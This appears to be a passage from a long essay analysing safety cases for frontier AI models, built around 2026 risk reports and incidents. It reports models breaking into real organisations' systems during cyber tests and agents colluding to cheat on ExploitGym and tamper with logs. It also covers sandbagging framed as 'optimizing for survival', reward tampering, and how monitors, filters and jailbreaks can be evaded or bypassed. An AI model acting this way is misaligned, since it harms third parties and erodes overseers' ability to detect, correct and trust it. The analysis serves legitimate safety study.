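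Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and that person might not work for the developer. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% without changing the model. A released model's score could rise in a similar way between two rounds of testing, and the developer might learn of it only after other people had begun using the new method.

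## Whether harm by the model itself needs weapon capabilities

Developers publish so much about biology and hacking tests that a reader could conclude that misalignment matters only once a model could help build a weapon. That could mean three different things:

- Necessity: a model can't cause a catastrophe by itself unless it has weapon capabilities, which here include the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack.
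- Sufficiency: a model that has weapon capabilities deserves concern about misalignment, whatever else it lacks.
- Early warning: weapon capabilities are a sign of general ability, so a model without them is probably too weak to do serious harm in other ways.

The claim that weapon capabilities are enough for a model to cause harm by itself is the easiest to accept, especially for cyberattacks, which a capable model can carry out without help. But it doesn't mean that developers can ignore misalignment in a model that lacks these capabilities.

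Evidence from Anthropic's models gives the early-warning version some support. The company strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out dangerous biological capabilities. In August 2026 it still judged its models bad at acting against its wishes unnoticed. On that evidence, the warning from biology came at least a year before any strong ability to act unnoticed. But this order isn't guaranteed. If a developer left virology out of the training data, the model would do badly on biology tests but might be just as good at writing code inside the company without supervision. As developers get better at removing weapon knowledge, its absence becomes weaker evidence that a model can't cause harm itself.

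### Routes that need access and trust

The argument that weapon capabilities aren't necessary is that a misaligned model could cause harm in other ways. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, considers a model that a powerful organisation uses heavily, for example to write critical code. If misaligned, such a model could use its position to distort decisions, plant security weaknesses or alter the results of safety research.

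Mowshowitz lists the eight routes in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report by which the model itself could cause harm. The model could do safety research badly across the board, or undermine particular pieces of it. It could leave backdoors in code for later models, or poison their training data. It could escape and operate by itself, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments. The April update covered the first six.

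Hacking skill would help with some of these routes, especially escape, but a model could corrupt safety research without it if people gave it the research to do, relied on the results and didn't notice what was wrong with them. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to do most of what the routes involve, so the company couldn't rule out any of them by pointing to limited access alone. The risk assessment therefore depends heavily on covert capability, the ability to act against a developer's wishes without anyone noticing.

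Models sometimes misbehave when people trust them with work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. In experiments the year before, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. None of this required weapon capabilities. But deceiving a company for months while its staff review the work is much harder than misbehaving in one case study.

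Anthropic is worried about sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and a model could commit such sabotage without having weapon capabilities. Anthropic's example of the scale was a proportional increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as from 2% to 3%. The later catastrophe might well involve a weapon, but that weapon might come from a more powerful successor years afterwards. Weapon capabilities might therefore be necessary somewhere in the chain of events, but not in the model that starts it, which is the one evaluators have to judge.

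The inability argument still holds if C is replaced with a different ability. If a route to catastrophe requires covert capability, the probability of a catastrophe through that route is at most the probability that the model has that capability, and a low virology score does little to lower the latter.

### Thresholds for misalignment

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a separate threshold for misalignment that doesn't mention weapons. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could, "either deliberately or inadvertently", carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

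Reliance and access describe how people use a model rather than what it can do. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model wider access to its systems, even before any release. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use internally, where a model might influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The strongest model in the August report, Model 2, was unreleased. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

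Anthropic recommends that a case for safety begin with what the model can't do. While the risk is "merely plausible", the case may be simple and rely heavily on capability limits. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should add monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. As with weapons, developers assess capability before propensity, but they have to measure a different capability.

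Google DeepMind has parallel thresholds for what it calls instrumental reasoning. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the lower level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that, without extra protections, the model would significantly undermine human control. At the upper level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's output, including its written reasoning.

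The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth or situational awareness came from related tests that Google DeepMind ran on leading models in 2025. The company ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either. It considered a model that failed these tests almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The outside reviewers had doubts about real use, and the results are also a year old, so they give little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

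### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic began publishing assessments of this risk as practice for future obligations under its policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the models that the company had deployed by that summer. The rating has risen since:

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
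| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model to date, but the model was also much more capable than its predecessors, worked with less supervision and was better at getting around restrictions. In the April rating, Anthropic judged that these changes outweighed the improvement in the model's behaviour.

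The August report defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nothing prevents. Anthropic then distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of situations and should therefore show up in testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Either kind is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

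Risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Mowshowitz points out that this is an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition. It is useful only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on them but argues that enough of them are low.

Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and act selectively.

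Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it hasn't seen any in earlier models. That observation and the models' good results in alignment tests would both be much weaker evidence if the models could hide misalignment well.

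Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring depends on the same claim. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a misaligned model would have to think about or attempt harm so often that the company would catch it at least once. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each attempt. Over a hundred independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one. But a model that could choose when to act might need only three attempts, and the chance would fall to 14%. If the model could also disguise its attempts so that the monitor caught only one in a thousand, the chance would be about 10% even over a hundred attempts. The attempts also aren't independent, because whatever gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

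Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capability is probably true for now. But he notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also doubts that the warning signs would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated covert capabilities and that they might change suddenly with scale.

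Much of the monitoring relies on the models' written reasoning, but a model may learn to hide its actual reasoning if the developer rewards or penalises what it writes there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on this reasoning. Anthropic overhauled its training system in April 2026, partly to stop this happening again.

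By Anthropic's own reasoning, the risk from the eight routes was very low, but the company rated it as low. Mowshowitz attributes this to increased uncertainty, while SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models attacked real systems. Both can be true, since the incidents gave the company a reason to trust its assessments less. Mowshowitz adds that the overall rating couldn't have been very low anyway. The overall risk is at least as high as the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone trains into a model, and Anthropic rated that risk as low.

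### METR's two reviews

METR published separate reviews of the report's sections on misalignment and automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

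With that access, a reviewer can judge whether the argument is coherent, but can't check the logs and test results behind it. This is a serious limitation when the main claim is that the models aren't hiding anything important.

METR had much better access for the other review, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they hadn't.

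The disagreement is about the speed of research, but it also matters for misalignment. As models do more of a company's research, they get more access and people rely on them more. The routes to sabotage depend on this access and reliance, which can grow even if the models get no better at hiding.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their cyber capabilities, whereas sabotage of safety research is still a hypothetical danger.

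The attack on Hugging Face involved the most agents by far. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the results, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and July 13 to help each other cheat on ExploitGym. They found a universal cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, which was an offshoot of this effort. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at those seven days.

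OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a seventh run, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

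All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from the same outside company. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Claude model | What it did | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after trying and failing to abort its task |
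| Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, treated it as part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, decided it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

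Unlike Anthropic, Britain's AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's July review was about one in 23,500 runs. The tasks, models and access differed too much to treat either figure as the general rate at which Claude attacks real systems. A model's propensity can depend heavily on the situation, so a low rate in one kind of test may not carry over to another.

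Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from different points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

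Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The new analysis also weakened one of the encouraging findings from July, that the internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop. In most reruns, it continued the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer released models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

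### Harm without a wish to harm

Claude did harm in Anthropic's four incidents because it kept trying to finish a task. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

This exposes a gap in a safety argument based on covert capability, which assumes that a company will notice misbehaviour if the model can't hide it. Claude didn't try to hide, yet Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the organisations it contacted in July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run, so misbehaviour could go unnoticed even if the model had no skill at deception.

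Monitoring has since improved, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. But its offline monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning. So biased reasoning can weaken oversight even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm. He argues that most of what happened at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process. Anthropic's definition is broader than that. Its policy covers inadvertent sabotage, and the April update includes the side effects of misaligned actions, though not honest mistakes. The objection is stronger against the evidence, because the claim about covert capability concerns a model that undermines oversight on purpose and is much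 less reassuring about a reckless one.

Another experiment by Anthropic shows how much training can change a model's propensities. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice about building biological weapons. The same model misbehaved less before this training.

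The training rewarded cheating and did not teach biology, so a test of weapon knowledge might have given both versions similar scores, even though the one rewarded for cheating was much more dangerous to leave unsupervised. The advice about weapons also shows that misalignment can add to the risk of misuse, because a model that will do anything for a good grade may help a malicious user who knows how to ask.

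### Testing as a source of risk

The break-ins happened during dangerous capability evaluations, partly because of how those tests are designed. To measure what a model can do, evaluators switch off its cyber safeguards, give it tools and tell it to break into something. Anthropic explains that cyber evaluations push models to be persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even rare failures become likely. If a failure occurs on average once in 23,500 runs, an evaluator who carries out 10,000 runs has about a 35% chance of at least one failure.

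A low score supports the inability argument more strongly when testers try harder to draw out the model's capabilities, but trying harder also makes the test more dangerous if the model turns out to be capable. Evaluators can't know in advance how strong the containment needs to be, because they run the test partly to find out.

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it improved their isolation and monitoring. It now asks outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, check that the isolation works and monitor every run live. Testers should also tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds and make sure the exercise can be solved, since agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. These measures would probably have prevented Anthropic's own incidents. They are less certain to stop a model like OpenAI's, which escaped a sealed environment through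 a previously unknown flaw.

Biology tests carry less of this risk, because a model that answers virology questions or writes a plan has no direct way to act in a laboratory.

### Why these were not catastrophes

The best defence of the weapons-first view is that none of Anthropic's incidents came close to a catastrophe. In July, Anthropic identified the most serious impact as access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The malicious package was online for about an hour. These incidents fall far below even California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

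Limited ability may explain some of that. In the three incidents described in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. But the incidents also show how little ability a real break-in can require. Opus 4.6 rarely turned Firefox flaws into working exploits and never completed AISI's simulated attack on a company, yet an early version of it broke into real systems. A developer could have argued from its scores that it wasn't a serious cyber weapon, but would still have been wrong to leave it unmonitored.

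Limited ability is a less convincing explanation for the newer models. Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's simulated attack before Mythos 5 published its package, and OpenAI's agents could find and use an unknown flaw. These models might have done more damage if they had aimed to. Their narrow goals probably protected people more than any lack of skill did, which is an argument about propensity.

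Capability limits offer more protection against slow sabotage, such as corrupting safety research, because a model would have to keep deceiving people who had many chances to examine its work. OpenAI's agents coordinated for days and tried to tamper with logs, but they left transcripts and messages that investigators could read. As long as models leave such records and somebody reads them in time, a developer has some reason to think the models can't yet carry out long, hidden sabotage.

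## What changes once the capability can no longer be ruled out

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they could not show to be below a dangerous capability threshold. They usually had no proof that the models were above it either, but they added protections anyway and defended the releases on grounds other than a lack of capability.

### The decisions in order

Anthropic made the first of these decisions with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold for known weapons but had improved on some proxy tasks, so the company decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks, and its result in the planning trial was close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside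 red-teamers also found that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons in real time. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for outsiders who report ways past the classifiers, and exemptions for vetted users. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which slows theft because the weights are a very large file. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

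OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its next models to reach its High level for biology. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) called it unacceptable to wait for a biological threat before deciding on safeguards. A month later, OpenAI gave the High rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software. No single result triggered the decision. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described OpenAI's earlier models as "already on the cusp" and reasoned that several small gains could together bring a model to the High level.

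The evidence was mixed. On ten questions that needed a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts rated its success on their own tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months. The agent scored below the median expert on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI responded by monitoring all biology requests, blocking answers that looked unsafe, sending some cases to human reviewers and suspending accounts.

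In February 2026 OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI tested separately for three skills that it had found in past severe attacks: finding and exploiting flaws, working consistently, and carrying out a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three. It completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough, but the score on the consistency test rose only from 87% to 90%, or about three more successes in 102 attempts.

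OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. The model failed the scenario that required it to evade a network's defences, and solved nothing in a harder outside test by Irregular. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions, monitored its use, and asked people who often used its riskier abilities to verify their identity.

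The warning about Astra came much more suddenly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that tests from the previous few days and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. It published no scores with the announcement. It tightened the isolation of its tests, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, which implies that some of that work had been running with weaker protection than the model required. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, after more tests.

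Anthropic still treats its strongest models as having reached the threshold for known biological weapons but not the one for new weapons. In practice, it acts partly as if they had crossed both, because the filters on Fable 5 cover a wide range of biological research with both beneficial and harmful uses, not only known weapons. Mowshowitz has concluded that he should take such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to find a way around a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically crossed the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour the thresholds they set, since commitments are meant to hold even when they are inconvenient.

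### From "it cannot" to "safeguards will stop it"

Once a model probably has the capability, the probability bound rules out almost nothing, and the developer has to show that P(H | C), the chance of a catastrophe given the capability, is small. For misuse, this is roughly a product of three factors, each of which assumes the ones before it:

P(H | C) ≈ P(someone tries) × P(safeguards fail) × P(the rest of the attack works)

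The developer learns about the first factor by studying users and about the second by attacking the safeguards. Capability tests help mainly with the third. For misalignment, the first factor is the chance that the model itself tries to do harm, so the developer needs evidence about its propensities. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the developer has moved from an inability argument to arguments based on control and trustworthiness.

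An imperfect filter can still be useful. Anthropic's experts thought a model would mostly help with a biological weapon through long, repeated interactions, not single facts. Suppose an attacker needs 20 dangerous answers and the filter blocks 90% of such requests at random. The attacker would have to ask about 200 times, and the company would have about 180 blocked requests to notice. But if the attacker finds a method that works every time, 20 requests are enough and none is blocked. This is why Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Its February 2026 Risk Report includes evidence on how available such methods are and how well the company closes them off.

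The calculation also shows that the argument holds only if the filter is switched on and somebody records the blocked requests, connects them to one person and acts on them.

The claim that a model *will not* do harm has weaker support than the claim that it cannot, because tests of propensity are less developed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for sabotage and deception before its release. When told to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human specialists. Without such instructions, it acted covertly in rare cases. Apollo noted that the gains in ability may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

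Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning was about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This is more direct evidence of sandbagging than a model recognising a test, and it weakens a developer's case for relying on the model's good behaviour.

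### Eleven months without filters

The safeguards argument has already failed once in public. Anthropic deployed its biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin, citing the August 2026 Risk Report, writes that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters are meant to stop.

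The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing triggered an alert. Tests of how well the filters resist attack would not have revealed the problem, since the filters worked wherever they ran. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

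After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered subjects with both good and bad uses.

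That is fairly reassuring, but the sample of red-teaming conversations was small. Finding no problems in 30 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with problems in up to about 35 of the 378. A malicious contractor would also have been hardest to spot in these conversations, because the contractors' job was to ask for dangerous help. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

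Anthropic concluded more broadly that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. It also raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered these platforms. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of the access only through an outside tip, and closed it within 90 minutes.

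Safeguards also change after a release, so a test at launch goes out of date. At regular intervals, SecureBio tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some that a model should answer and some that it should refuse. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that between October 29 and November 5, the share of harmless and borderline questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Over about a month, the share of hazardous questions that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Anthropic's change made its filters less restrictive with little apparent loss of safety, but anyone relying on the scores from Grok's launch would now overestimate its safeguards.

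### Five cases of biological misuse

Anthropic published five cases in September 2026 in which people had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), no company had previously shared such evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

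| The research | What Claude contributed | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting an animal virus with pandemic potential to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data, ideas and study design | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
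| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Designing new molecules from animal venoms | A catalogue and a design system | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

In the first two cases, the filters worked as Anthropic intended. The second case shows this more clearly. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

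The other three cases show a gap in the filters' coverage. Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from making *known* weapons, but the users in these cases were experts working on new molecules or on questions that matter equally to medicine. The filters let most of this work through by design. Protection against *new* weapons therefore depended much more on the limits of what the models involved could do, and Anthropic has become less sure of those limits. The company concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, because both kinds of user may ask the same question. It wants to offer such abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

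The five cases are weak evidence of how often safeguards fail, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and can't publish the ones it never detected. They also don't show whether the filters would stop a novice, since all five involved people with scientific training. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the five cases as evidence that such institutions routinely evade its controls, not that an attack is imminent.

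Enforcement was also hard to sustain. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first case in May 2026, but the operator of the platform they used was back within days. When Claude would have refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. This kept Anthropic from contributing to the work but did not necessarily make anyone else safer.

### Marginal and absolute risk

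A release may add little danger if rivals already offer similar models. The formula for marginal risk shows why:

Marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk with only the other models available

Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without AI and 2% when five companies offer equally capable, unprotected models, any one of which is enough for an attacker. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another and the risk stays at 2%. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, although together they have doubled the risk. This is a good reason for companies to publish both figures, as Anthropic does, and for governments to look mainly at the absolute one.

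By the same reasoning, one company's threshold can achieve less if a comparable model is available without safeguards, because an attacker can use that model instead of trying to defeat Anthropic's filters. The filters help only to the extent that Claude is more capable than the best unprotected model, and only while that lead lasts.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, matter most here, because no filter or ban reaches a private copy.

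The latest evidence suggests that some companies known for open-weight models are working hard to close the gap. Anthropic reports large campaigns of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, which makes Kimi. It also identified an effort by Zhipu to target the cyber capabilities of leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3. In Anthropic's experiments, the original model's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model, which could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

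Anthropic competes with these companies, and a count of exchanges measures the companies' effort, not what the resulting models can do. Direct comparisons of the models are scarcer. Reflection's small trial found no significant difference between its own model and Kimi K3 in helping novices plan, but it did not compare Kimi with the leading American models. In the misuse cases, researchers went to considerable trouble to reach Claude when other models were easier to get, which suggests they still found Claude more useful. But their platform switched to a more permissive model, which suggests the alternatives were good enough for at least some of the work.

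One developer's threshold probably still gives defenders time, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. OpenAI expects powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly whatever it does, so it considers helping defenders centrally important. In biology, it has called for measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens.

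### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

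In August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it described this as routine because it often trains exploratory versions for internal use, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The November pause is different because it applies to new frontier models in general and depends on the quality of the filters. It follows from the safeguards argument, since a company that accepts that its models are dangerous without good filters should not release them to everyone before the filters are ready. Outsiders could judge the decision to resume much better if Anthropic published the results the filters have to reach.

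The pause does not bind anyone else. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in training and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate does not cover the pause on releases, which could reduce misuse of Anthropic's own models while it lasts.

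### What capability tests are still for

After a model passes one threshold, its developer still has to test for the next, because the two require different protections. Anthropic, for example, needs tests to judge whether a model can help create new biological weapons, and a developer whose model is High for cyber needs to know whether it is also Critical. The case of Astra shows how little warning a company may get.

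Developers can also use tests to identify which models are safe to leave less protected. When Fable 5 detects a cyber request, it switches the user to Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI also sends some risky requests to a weaker model. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so a system that relies on safeguards still depends partly on an inability argument. The researcher confined to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 got limited help because those models also lacked the ability.

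Evaluators also need capability tests to judge the safeguards. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, and a model that answers dangerous questions badly may be of little use to an attacker. Counting how often a jailbreak gets an answer would not measure this loss. Running the same capability test on the jailbroken model and on a version without safeguards shows how much of the dangerous capability remains after the jailbreak.

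Finally, developers can run the same tests on other companies' models. A developer that wants to argue its release adds little marginal risk needs those results to show what attackers can already do with the alternatives, including open-weight models trained to stop refusing.
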